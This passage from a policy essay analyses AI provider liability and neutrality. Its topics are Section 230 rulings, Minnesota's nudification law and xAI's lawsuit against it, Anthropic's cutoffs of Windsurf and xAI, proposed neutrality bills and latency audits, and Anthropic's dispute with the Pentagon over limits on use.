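Seeborg still dismissed *Bouck* in June, because a federal law bars many securities fraud suits based on state law. The investors had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument turned their suit into a securities case. Another judge dismissed two similar suits in July for the same reason. The securities law has nothing to do with nude images, so it would not help xAI. But the March ruling is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and other courts do not have to follow it.

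By Seeborg's reasoning, a host that runs an open-weight image model would probably lose protection too, since its machines generate the picture. The host could reply that it offers a neutral tool and the user decides what to make, but Meta could have said something similar about a tool that improves any advertiser's message, honest or not. A company that only rents out hardware has a stronger argument, because its customer chooses and runs the model.

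### Google's role in Character.AI

Another case tested how far liability extends to a supplier. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, and Google, where the company's founders had worked on chatbots. She alleged that Google had contributed technology, staff and computing power.

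In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, dismissed one of Garcia's claims but let most of the case continue. She held that Character.AI was a product under product liability law, at least in its design, and that Google could be liable as a component maker if it had substantially participated in building its models into the app. She also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted the harm by knowingly providing substantial help. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no court decided whether Google was responsible.

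The ruling has limited relevance to cloud companies, because Garcia alleged a much closer relationship than an ordinary server rental and Conway had to assume her allegations were true. The component theory poses a greater risk to a company in xAI's position, because the image model is the dangerous component in an app that undresses people, and its supplier can test it before selling access.

### What HF 1606 prohibits

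Minnesota's legislators passed the nudification law, HF 1606, with one vote against, and it took effect on August 1, 2026. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service" from letting users nudify images with it or nudifying images for them. The law also bans advertising such a service.

Minnesota's law defines nudifying as altering or generating an image so that it shows an intimate part of an identifiable person that the original did not show. The result must be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the body part belongs to the person depicted. The law takes its definition of "intimate part" from the state's criminal code, which includes the inner thigh, buttocks and breast, so an edit that puts a fully dressed man in a tight swimsuit can count.

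The state can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The person depicted can also sue for up to three times the actual damages, plus punitive damages. A company can be liable even if it did not know about the image, and even if the person depicted consented to it.

Minnesota's law exempts a service that requires the user's "technical skill", which it defines as substantial and individual skill or judgment in shaping the output. Painting a nude body by hand in Photoshop takes such skill, unlike typing "remove her clothes".

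The last clause of the Minnesota law preserves any protection a company has under Section 230. The clause probably does little for companies that generate images, if *Bouck* is right, but it could matter a great deal to companies that only carry or store them.

If the law applied to the Tennessee facts, it would clearly cover the app. It would probably also cover a company that runs the model behind the app, because access through an API is a "service" and the company's machines do the nudifying. For the same reasons, it would probably cover an independent host of an open-weight image model, even one that never advertised the ability to nudify. A website that offers weights for download might be covered as well, since the law mentions downloads and many image models need only a simple prompt once they are running.

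A company that rents out bare hardware is a harder case. "Other service" is broad enough to include a rented server, and the company lets its customer use that server. The technical skill exemption may not help the company, because setting up a server takes skill but does not shape a particular picture. But the state describes the law as a rule about whether a tool may have a certain feature, and a rented chip has no nudification feature to remove. The word "allow" also suggests some practical ability to prevent the use. A court would probably read the law to exclude the hardware company for these reasons, or protect it under Section 230, but the text doesn't settle whether the law covers it.

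### xAI's objections and the state's replies

xAI sued on July 27. It accepted that Minnesota may ban the distribution of fake nude images of people who have not consented, but argued that the law goes much further. According to Levy and Ortutay (2026), in *xAI sues Minnesota over law banning AI 'nudification' tech*, it complained that the law contains no safe harbor for companies that try in good faith to prevent such images. It also objected to being liable without knowledge or intent. If users got past its safeguards 100,000 times, the maximum penalty would be $50 billion.

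The Minnesota Attorney General's Office replied in its *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that xAI's own figures on suspensions and reports prove it can identify abuse. That is a fair answer to a company that has seen tens of thousands of violations and can switch the feature off, but a poor one to a small host that filters carefully and misses one image. The law treats both companies alike.

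xAI's other main objection concerns free speech. It said that the law would catch lawful pictures of shirtless men, swimwear and political satire, such as an image of two well-known governors as sumo wrestlers. The state argued that parody is exempt because a reasonable person would not believe it. But the law asks whether the body part looks real, not whether anyone believes the scene, so a realistic picture of a shirtless governor could break the law even if everyone got the joke. The state also suggested making such satire in Photoshop, which few people can do well.

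The state has a stronger case on sexual images of real children, because several appeals courts have held that the First Amendment does not protect them. It also has a good answer to xAI's claim that existing laws are enough. The federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to remove intimate images after a complaint, but by then the image exists and may have spread. More than half of victims don't know who made the images, according to testimony the state cites, so they often have nobody else to sue.

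Minnesota also argued that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, because Grok is a tool that helps users create content. This argument could backfire, because the best way to claim Section 230 protection is also to say that the images are the users' content, which the Tennessee plaintiffs deny. The state can partly avoid the problem by saying that xAI's machines make the images without xAI expressing anything, but a court would still have to accept that a company can create content without speaking.

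Donovan Frank, a federal judge in Minnesota, has not decided any of these constitutional questions. In *Order* (2026), Frank refused on July 31 to block the law temporarily, because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed and filed its request only three days before it took effect. On September 4 he refused a longer injunction for similar reasons. He wrote that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). Days later he declined to suspend the law during xAI's appeal, according to Miller's *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal* (2026).

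The Eighth Circuit Court of Appeals suspended Minnesota's nudification law on October 2, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). It is the latest public ruling, and it leaves unclear whether the judges doubted the law's constitutionality or only wanted to keep things as they were while they considered the appeal.

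The law had two months to affect Grok before the suspension. xAI said it disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and that its system blocked or restricted over 10 percent more image-editing prompts from the state (Ticong, 2026, *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok*). The threat of penalties therefore changed the product faster than the lawsuits had. But xAI has not published how many of the extra blocked prompts were attempts to undress someone and how many were harmless.

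### What each liability rule would make a host do

Minnesota's law imposes strict liability, meaning that a company is liable even if it was careful and knew nothing. Under Texas's knowledge-based rule, the owner of a website or app is liable if it knew that the person had not consented, or if it fails to remove the image promptly after a complaint. Hosts would instead be immune if courts applied Section 230 to generated images.

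| Rule | A model host would probably | A hardware company would probably |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Block most edits of real people, or drop image editing | Turn away image apps, or make them promise to cover any penalties |
| Liability for what it knows | Act on complaints, and perhaps avoid looking for abuse | Act on complaints |
| Immunity | Filter only as far as customers, investors or criminal law require | Wait for a court order |

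The size of the penalty matters as much as the rule. Suppose a host handles a million image edits a month at five cents each, and 1,000 of them are attempts to undress someone. A filter that stops 95 percent of those lets 50 through. At Minnesota's maximum of $500,000 each, the host would owe $25 million on revenue of $50,000. Even with a filter that stops 99 percent, it would owe $5 million. The host would drop the feature, and people restoring family photographs would lose it too. With the 95 percent filter, an average penalty below $1,000 would let the host keep some revenue and still give it a reason to improve the filter. Courts could set penalties that low, but a small host might not want to rely on that.

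One clear advantage of strict liability is that a host gains nothing by staying ignorant. Under a knowledge-based rule, a host that keeps no records may be safer than one that checks. *Bouck* shows how this could happen. Meta said that software, not people, had reviewed the scam ads, and Seeborg replied that Meta could not use this to claim it "had no idea what was going on". Goldman criticizes him for moving too quickly past the question of when a machine's owner knows something. If courts decide that a host knows whatever its filter flags, a host with no filter would know less and might be liable for less. A legislature could prevent this by also holding hosts liable for abuse they should have noticed.

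Notice also tends to come too late. The Tennessee teenager learned of her images only after they were circulating, and she could not tell which company's model had made them. Knowledge-based liability works better against the app itself. If an app advertises that it undresses people, its supplier can learn this from the advertising.

Immunity is the option closest to neutrality. It would protect lawful images and small hosts, and federal criminal law would still apply. But it would leave victims to pursue an anonymous user or an app in another country. Immunity is acceptable for a company that only rents out hardware, because the company can't see the images or block one without closing the whole account, but it is much harder to justify for a company whose own model makes the image.

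A better rule for model hosts would combine liability with the safe harbor that xAI says Minnesota left out. A host would escape penalties for occasional failures if it used filters that met a published standard, tested them regularly and responded quickly to complaints. Strict liability punishes even careful hosts for such failures. The safe harbor would protect xAI only if its safeguards worked for customers of outside apps as well as its own users.

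Federal law makes it a crime to possess child sexual abuse material, with no clear exception for a company checking whether its own model can produce it. DiResta and Szóka support a proposal by Stanford researchers to protect good-faith testing, and would extend that protection to outside auditors. Without that change, hosts would have to prove that their filters work to qualify for a safe harbor, but would be afraid to run the most important test.

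## Anthropic and Windsurf, and the proposals for AI neutrality

In June 2025 Anthropic stopped selling most of its Claude models to Windsurf, a startup that made an AI coding tool. OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and nobody had accused Windsurf or its users of harming anyone. People who want a neutrality law for AI providers now use the cutoff as their leading example.

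### Less than a week's notice

Windsurf built an editor for programmers and bought the models behind it from several developers. Ramzanali and Rajan recount that by April 2025 its revenue was running at $100 million a year and OpenAI had begun talks to buy it for $3 billion. In early May the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic told Windsurf that it was withdrawing nearly all the capacity it sold the company for three Claude models.

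Windsurf had less than a week to prepare. It said in its *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), which Cognition, a later owner, still publishes, that it had always been willing to pay. It could get some Claude capacity from other inference providers, but not enough at such short notice. So it removed the three models for free users, unless they paid Anthropic directly through their own accounts. It also cut the price of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by a quarter. Some users still left for Windsurf's competitors.

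Anthropic gave two explanations. A spokesperson said the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told a conference that selling Claude to OpenAI would be "odd". He also mentioned a shortage of computing power, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). Both explanations could be true, because a company without enough capacity has to turn away some customers, and one about to join its main competitor is an obvious choice. But Anthropic also sells Claude Code, which competes with Windsurf, so it stood to gain from the cut whichever explanation was true.

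Later events suggest that the buyer mattered more than the shortage. OpenAI's purchase fell through, partly because Windsurf was worried about OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. In July Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion deal, and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought the rest of the company. Within two days of the news of that sale, Windsurf's paid users had direct access to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4. The shortage may also have eased, since Anthropic had been adding capacity, but it is unlikely to have eased that same week by chance.

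### xAI's engineers, and then Cursor itself

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's own access to Claude. OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its models and compare responses to safety tests, according to VentureBeat. Such comparisons can benefit the public because a rival has the skill and motive to find a model's faults.

In January 2026, xAI employees found they could no longer use Claude in Cursor, then the largest independent coding tool. xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against "all its major competitors". Cursor kept its own access to Claude. Ramzanali and Rajan consider the block an abuse of Anthropic's position because it targeted a customer of Anthropic's customer.

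Later reporting helps Anthropic's case. Kay's *How xAI Went From Chasing Anthropic to Powering It* describes a long "cat-and-mouse game" in which xAI used Claude to develop its own products. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI reportedly trained its coding models on Claude outputs* reports that xAI had trained a coding model on Claude's answers for months, and that after January its engineers continued through personal accounts and an intermediary called Blackbox AI. If so, xAI was both a rival and a customer that had broken the rules, and the block didn't stop it from using Claude.

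However, the rule it broke is very broad. Anthropic's commercial terms prohibit using Claude to train competing models or "to build a competing product or service". Read literally, that covers every coding tool that competes with Claude Code, including Windsurf and Cursor. When so many customers are technically in breach, the supplier can choose which of them to enforce the rule against. Amazon's ban on "otherwise objectionable" content gave it similar discretion with Parler.

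Cursor faced a similar cutoff after SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of the company on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide its upcoming Astra model. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them.

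Cursor had less to lose than Windsurf. OpenAI's models handled only about 5 percent of its traffic, according to Channel Insider's *OpenAI to Cut Cursor Off From Its Models After SpaceX Acquisition* (2026), and its new owner made its own models. Cursor also had 75 days' notice, the most its contract allowed.

OpenAI never carried out the cutoff. It extended the deadline, and on December 2 it announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool and adds Astra. SpaceX had just renamed the tool Grok Build. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, OpenAI said the agreement also strengthens protections on how customers may use its models' outputs.

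Grok Build, which is owned by xAI's parent company, SpaceX, also offers Claude, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). Anthropic had found it odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, but it may allow this because it now depends on SpaceX too. Anthropic was so short of computing power in 2026 that it rented space in xAI's Colossus data centers, as Willison noted. Since each company can cut the other off, both have a good reason not to, but a startup like Windsurf has no such protection.

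### How concentrated the market is

A duty to treat customers equally makes most sense when they have few alternatives. Ramzanali and Rajan draw on *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in which law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for applying the tools of utility law to AI. Their argument starts from the very high cost of training a leading model and the low cost of answering one more question, which let a developer with many customers undercut one with few.

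Suppose a model costs $500 million to train and $1 per million tokens to run. One developer selling a quadrillion tokens breaks even at $1.50 per million. If two developers each train such a model and split the sales evenly, each must charge $2 to break even. Narechania and Sitaraman expect such a concentrated market to lead to extractive prices, worse service and developers favoring their own products.

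Utility law usually responds by requiring equal treatment, as courts and Congress required of carriers. A stronger remedy is to bar the supplier from competing with its customers. In 1906, Congress barred railroads from hauling most goods they had produced themselves. A similar rule for AI would make Anthropic choose between selling Claude to others and selling Claude Code. Ramzanali and Rajan ask only for equal treatment.

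Businesses now spend $177 billion a year on using AI, more than four times as much as a year ago, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), which draws on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives Menlo's estimates of who receives the money paid for API access to language models. Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, which does well in those estimates.

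| Share of business spending on model APIs | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 percent | 55 percent |
| OpenAI | 27 percent | 31 percent |
| Google | 21 percent | 9 percent |
| All others | 12 percent | 5 percent |

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. With these figures, the total is about 2,800 for 2025 and 4,100 for 2026. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if the total is above 1,800.

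The market looks less concentrated when measured by tokens than by spending. Open-weight models, which many hosts can serve, account for 19 percent of the tokens American businesses use but only 4 percent of the spending. They cost an average of 13 cents per million tokens, compared with about 70 cents for closed models. Since most businesses still pay the higher price, they presumably don't consider the cheaper models good substitutes for their main work.

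The main economic objection to a neutrality law is that a market leader can be overtaken within months, so it risks a lot by mistreating customers. OpenAI had half the market at the end of 2023, and Anthropic has since overtaken it. In August 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported a shift back toward OpenAI among businesses tracked by Ramp, an expense management company. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reported that xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast was the most used model on OpenRouter in the first week of December 2025.

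Ramzanali and Rajan reply that such a market may be a "serial monopoly", in which each leader has monopoly power for a while and can do lasting damage with it. The Windsurf case gives this some support, because users started leaving within days. The top three developers' combined share also rose from 88 percent in 2025 to 95 percent in 2026. A new leader may be no safer as a supplier for a coding startup, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell coding tools.

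Small customers also have little bargaining power. Using Ramp's data, Kharazian (2026) found in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that one percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. A provider would hesitate to drop one of those businesses, but it could lose most of the others with little effect on its income.

### The Vanderbilt bill, clause by clause

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator published Ramzanali and Rajan's draft statute. Clause (a), modeled on Section 202 of the Communications Act, sets a general ban on unjust discrimination among similarly situated customers. The ban covers rate limits and access to new versions, and it counts the provider's own businesses and partners as customers. Anthropic would therefore have to treat Claude Code as a customer and offer comparable outside tools comparable terms.

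Clause (b) bans five specific practices.

| Banned practice | Example |
|---|---|
| Bundling a model with a product it does not require | A subscription that combines model access with online storage |
| Favoring affiliates when computing power is short | Slowing outside coding tools at busy times to keep the provider's own tool fast |
| Charging customers for switching models or using several | An extra fee for apps that also offer a competitor's model |
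| Using an app's private business information to compete with it | Studying a startup's traffic to decide which features to copy |
| Making access depend on any of these practices | Selling only to apps that agree to hand over such information |

Clause (c) requires providers to publish their prices, including discounts, and their policies on refusing service and on whose requests get priority. Clause (d) lists exceptions. Clause (e) applies the rules to anyone who offers a "foundation model" over interstate communications, with no minimum size, and it defines such a model so loosely that a company selling a spam filter might qualify. A small open-weight host would have the same duties as OpenAI, even though its customers can easily leave.

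The draft does not specify who would enforce it. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the FCC or another agency, possibly with lawsuits by states and private parties. They prefer legislation to an FTC rule, which would certainly be challenged in court, and to voluntary promises, which companies have little reason to keep.

The bill would probably cause more disputes over prices than over cutoffs. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside coding tools that logged in with customers' flat-rate Claude subscriptions, which cost up to $200 a month. A developer quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices. An outside toolmaker that paid those prices and charged $200 a month would lose more than $800 on such a customer.

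Anthropic said the outside tools caused errors that it couldn't diagnose. It could also argue that it can afford to offer a flat rate only because its own tool limits how fast people use the service. The bill allows different tiers of service at different prices, so a regulator would have to decide whether a cheap tier that works only with the provider's own product is an ordinary discount or unjust discrimination.

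### A rival, a fraudster and a lawful app

Ramzanali and Rajan say their bill would have stopped Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf. That is probably right, but it depends on the meaning of "similarly situated", which the draft doesn't define. Anthropic could argue that a startup about to join OpenAI differs from other startups, because OpenAI might use Claude's answers to improve its own models. If a court agreed, the bill would not have prevented the cutoff that inspired it. Congress could avoid this by adding that competing with the provider does not by itself make a customer different.

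xAI's use of Claude through Cursor is harder. The bill prohibits indirect discrimination, so it could protect a customer's customer. But a rule against training competing models on Claude's answers applies to everyone, and Anthropic could enforce it against xAI without treating it differently from any other violator.

Customers who commit fraud should be the easiest for a provider to refuse. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). Under clause (d)(1), providers need not serve companies controlled by a foreign adversary, which probably covers all three.

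Clause (d)(3) would cover an American who uses a model to write to pensioners and swindle them, but it contains a drafting mistake. Clause (d) begins by stating that nothing in the bill shall "require" a provider to do the things it lists. That wording works for the first exception, on serving foreign adversaries. But (d)(3) lists "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity", so the clause means that a provider doesn't have to guard against fraud, without stating that it may.

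The proposal's main text makes clear that Ramzanali and Rajan meant to let providers act against fraud. A court would probably allow it anyway, since a swindler and an honest customer are not similarly situated. But a provider that only suspected fraud would have less legal protection than the drafters intended, and a customer who was cut off could sue for discrimination. The drafters could fix this by stating that nothing in the bill prevents a provider from taking reasonable steps against fraud.

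A provider may consider a lawful app harmful, such as one that sells romantic chatbot companions to lonely adults. The general rule would seem to let the provider refuse all such apps, as long as it didn't offer a companion itself. It could not refuse one and serve another just like it. This is sensible because it leaves providers free to have a behavioral policy but stops them from enforcing it only against competitors.

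The bill is less helpful with uses that are lawful but dangerous. For example, a startup might want a model's help redesigning viruses for gene therapy. The work is legal, but a provider might reasonably limit such help to a few laboratories whose staff and security it has checked. None of the exceptions explicitly covers this limit. The provider would have to argue that the vetted laboratories and the startup are not similarly situated, or that refusing the startup was reasonable, and it would not know whether the argument worked until a regulator or judge decided.

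OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their most capable hacking models to registered organizations, so the problem already exists. An explicit exception for published safety rules would solve most of it, provided each company's own products had to follow the same rules.

### Neutral Inference and its 15 percent test

Besanson and Celani (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, would regulate far fewer companies. They expect that a provider trying to weaken a rival would avoid anything as visible as the Windsurf cutoff. It could instead answer the rival's requests a little more slowly, or give it new features later, without changing the posted price. The rival would be "living but not thriving", and the provider could blame capacity, safety or abuse prevention.

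The Neutral Inference proposal applies only when three conditions hold. First, apps depend on the provider so heavily that switching would mean substantial rebuilding or a worse or more expensive product. Second, the provider also sells products that compete with those apps. Third, it can disadvantage rivals by means other than price.

Anthropic clearly met the last two conditions in 2025. The first is debatable, because Windsurf steered its users to Gemini within days but still lost some of them. Anthropic now receives 55 percent of API spending, so it would find it harder to deny that apps depend on it.

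A provider that qualifies would have three duties. It must give similar outside customers the same quality of service as its own products, after allowing for real differences in cost and risk. If its model chooses among outside services, such as travel sites, the provider must keep records of which were eligible, which the model chose, and whether commercial ties affected the choice. It must also offer similar buyers fair and nondiscriminatory terms and settle disputes quickly.

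Auditors would check the first duty by sending repeated test requests. Besanson and Celani suggest measuring the slowest responses, for instance by the time within which 95 percent of requests finish. An auditor would flag a gap of more than 15 percent that persists over a rolling seven-day window, unless the provider can document an objective reason. The same threshold would apply to how often the provider rejects requests.

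With invented numbers, suppose an auditor compares a provider's own coding tool with a rival's for a week.

| What the auditor compares | Provider's tool | Rival's tool | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 2.00 seconds | 2.60 seconds | 30 percent |
| Requests from the same region and service tier | 2.00 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 20 percent |
| The same, using only prompts that neither tool has stored | 2.15 seconds | 2.40 seconds | 12 percent |

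The first gap is misleading because some of the rival's servers are farther away. The second exceeds the threshold, but the provider's tool runs next to the model and can reuse work from earlier prompts, which makes it faster without deliberate favoritism. When the auditor removes that advantage, the gap falls below 15 percent. Besanson and Celani accept efficiencies of this kind, so the provider passes. A stricter auditor might ask why the rival couldn't use the same storage to reuse its own earlier work.

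The 15 percent threshold is too loose for constant delays and too strict for rare events. A provider could keep a rival 14 percent slower forever. If a coding task takes 200 calls at 2 seconds each, the provider's tool finishes in 6 minutes 40 seconds and the rival's in 7 minutes 36 seconds, a difference an impatient programmer will notice. For rare events, suppose the provider rejects 100 of 10,000 requests from its own tool and 120 of 10,000 from the rival's. The gap is 20 percent, but chance could easily explain it.

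Besanson and Celani offer the 15 percent figure as an example and don't derive it from data, and they present no measurements showing that any provider slows its rivals. But the audit needs neither the model's weights nor users' private data, so a regulator could try it before deciding whether a law is necessary.

The audit would not help against an open refusal like the one Windsurf faced, which the duty to offer fair terms would cover. European law doesn't fill the gap either. Its cloud rules help customers switch providers but don't protect customers whose provider cuts them off, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026). Nobody has ruled on whether those rules cover model APIs. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) reports that the European Commission also decided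 not to extend its Digital Markets Act, which bans large platforms from favoring their own products, to generative AI.

### Whether customers may train rivals on the output

A more demanding kind of neutrality would let customers use a model's answers for any lawful purpose, including training a competitor. The case for it rests partly on the inconsistency of AI developers, who trained their models on other people's writing, often without permission, and now forbid others to train competing models on the output. OpenAI says xAI's terms are similar to its own, yet Musk has called training on a competitor's output standard practice in the industry. Customers can also fairly ask why the seller should control how they use answers they have paid for.

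The argument against it is that copying costs much less than the original work. If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's complaint produced 2,000 tokens at $15 per million, the whole collection would cost $480,000, while Ramzanali and Wheeler put the cost of building a model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The copy would not match the original in everything, but if it came close enough to take away customers, developers would have less reason to pay for the next model. They might respond by selling their best models to fewer customers, which would hurt the startups that neutrality is supposed to protect.

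Copying a model's skill at programming or hacking also creates a safety risk, because the developer doing the copying has no obligation to copy the model's safeguards.

These objections apply to large-scale training, which is only one of the uses Anthropic's terms prohibit. They don't justify stopping a rival from testing Claude's safety, or a startup from building a better code editor. A law could let providers ban large-scale training and require them to permit the other two uses. The Vanderbilt bill doesn't specify whether it would make this distinction.

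### Scarce capacity and safety as an excuse

Anthropic's other explanation, a lack of capacity, has become more credible with time. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the company planned for tenfold growth and saw about eightyfold. A neutrality rule can't create more chips, so equal treatment during a shortage means sharing the shortfall among customers.

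Suppose a provider has 100 units of capacity, its own coding tool wants 60 and outside apps want 80. If everyone takes the same proportional cut, the provider's tool gets about 43 units and the outside apps get 57. The provider would complain that it built the capacity and can't use as much of it as it wants. It could raise prices to reduce outside demand, but that wouldn't restrain its own tool, because the provider would be paying itself. The ban on favoring affiliates in a shortage would therefore be among the bill's most valuable clauses for startups and among the most burdensome for providers. Exempting capacity that a provider reserves in advance for its own products would reduce the burden, but it would also let the provider leave its rivals with almost no capacity by reserving nearly all of it.

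Safety reasons for refusing to supply a customer are harder to check than capacity reasons. OpenAI's notice to Cursor cited both distrust of Musk's companies and safety, saying that OpenAI had "a new level of accountability" for how people used Astra. Three months later, OpenAI agreed to supply Astra to the same owner with new protections. Those protections may have dealt with a real danger, OpenAI may have used the threat of a cutoff to get better terms from a competitor, or both. The public record doesn't settle it. Under the Vanderbilt bill, OpenAI might have had to keep supplying Cursor while it negotiated, leaving it with less leverage to obtain the protections.

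A neutrality law could also make providers too hesitant to act against real abuse. Suppose a provider that sells its own coding tool suspects, without proof, that another company's coding app is helping criminals write malicious software. People may get hurt while the provider waits for proof. But if it acts and is wrong, the app can sue, and the provider's decision will look self-serving, so its lawyers would often advise it to wait.

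Testing a provider's own products can help a regulator tell whether it cut off a customer for safety or commercial reasons. If the provider cuts off an outside coding tool for allowing dangerous requests, the regulator can send the same requests to the provider's tool. If that tool answers them, the safety explanation is hard to believe. The test works even when the provider keeps its evidence about the customer confidential, and it lets the provider act first and justify the cutoff afterward. It fails when the danger comes from who the customer is rather than from what the tool does, as OpenAI said was the case with SpaceX.

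## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over limits on use

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was about how the department might use Claude, whereas Anthropic cut off Windsurf because of who was about to own it. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to be neutral toward content and demanded a contract that allowed every lawful use. Anthropic refused, and in March 2026 the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk.

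### Two limits, and the demand to drop them

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Judge Rita Lin lists the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The military used a version called Claude Gov under looser terms than the public's. Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks a target on its own.

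The Pentagon accepted these terms for a long time. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall it asked Anthropic to remove every restriction. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into all its AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

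Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for each limit. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run a weapon by itself, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency might lawfully hold thousands of scattered records about a person, and a model could turn them into a detailed profile in seconds.

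The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It still rejected any restriction because it objected to a company having a say. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated with Amodei, later said Anthropic had wanted the military to call the company in real time for permission to make an exception. If so, the Pentagon had good reason to object, since an officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's permission.

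On February 24 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Using the Act this way would have given Anthropic a duty to serve much like a common carrier's, but toward only one customer. Lin pointed out that the two threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

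Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours. In a leaked memo, Amodei reportedly dismissed that deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater", but this is weak evidence of the terms because it comes from a competitor. Hegseth had told Anthropic that none of the Pentagon's other suppliers had ever raised the same concerns. His January order covered all AI contracts, so any developer negotiating with the Pentagon would have faced the same demand.

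### What the designation does to contractors and clouds

Hegseth made the designation under two laws with similar wording, and the differences turned out to matter a great deal.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems protected | National security systems, such as those for intelligence and weapons | Government information technology more broadly |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
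| Conduct feared | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data theft or other manipulation |
| Ruling | Lin set the designation aside on August 27, 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, 2–1, on September 25, 2026 |

On March 26, Lin suspended the first designation and Trump's and Hegseth's orders. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second designation. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supplies during a conflict. The Pentagon therefore kept removing Claude. By September, 90 percent of its classified AI work had moved to other suppliers, according to *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026).

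The ban's effect on contractors depends on which version applies. Suppose an aircraft maker uses Claude for its payroll and also sells the Pentagon a Claude-based system for scheduling repairs to fighter jets. Under Hegseth's announcement, it would have had to stop both. Government lawyers later said the Section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a defense project, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. On that reading, the company could keep using Claude for payroll. It could even use an ordinary Claude license to write software for a national security system, unless the Pentagon separately told it not to.

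Many companies would rather avoid Anthropic than study the distinction. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with defense. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if all the measures took effect. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested contractors assess whether to drop Anthropic's products altogether, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

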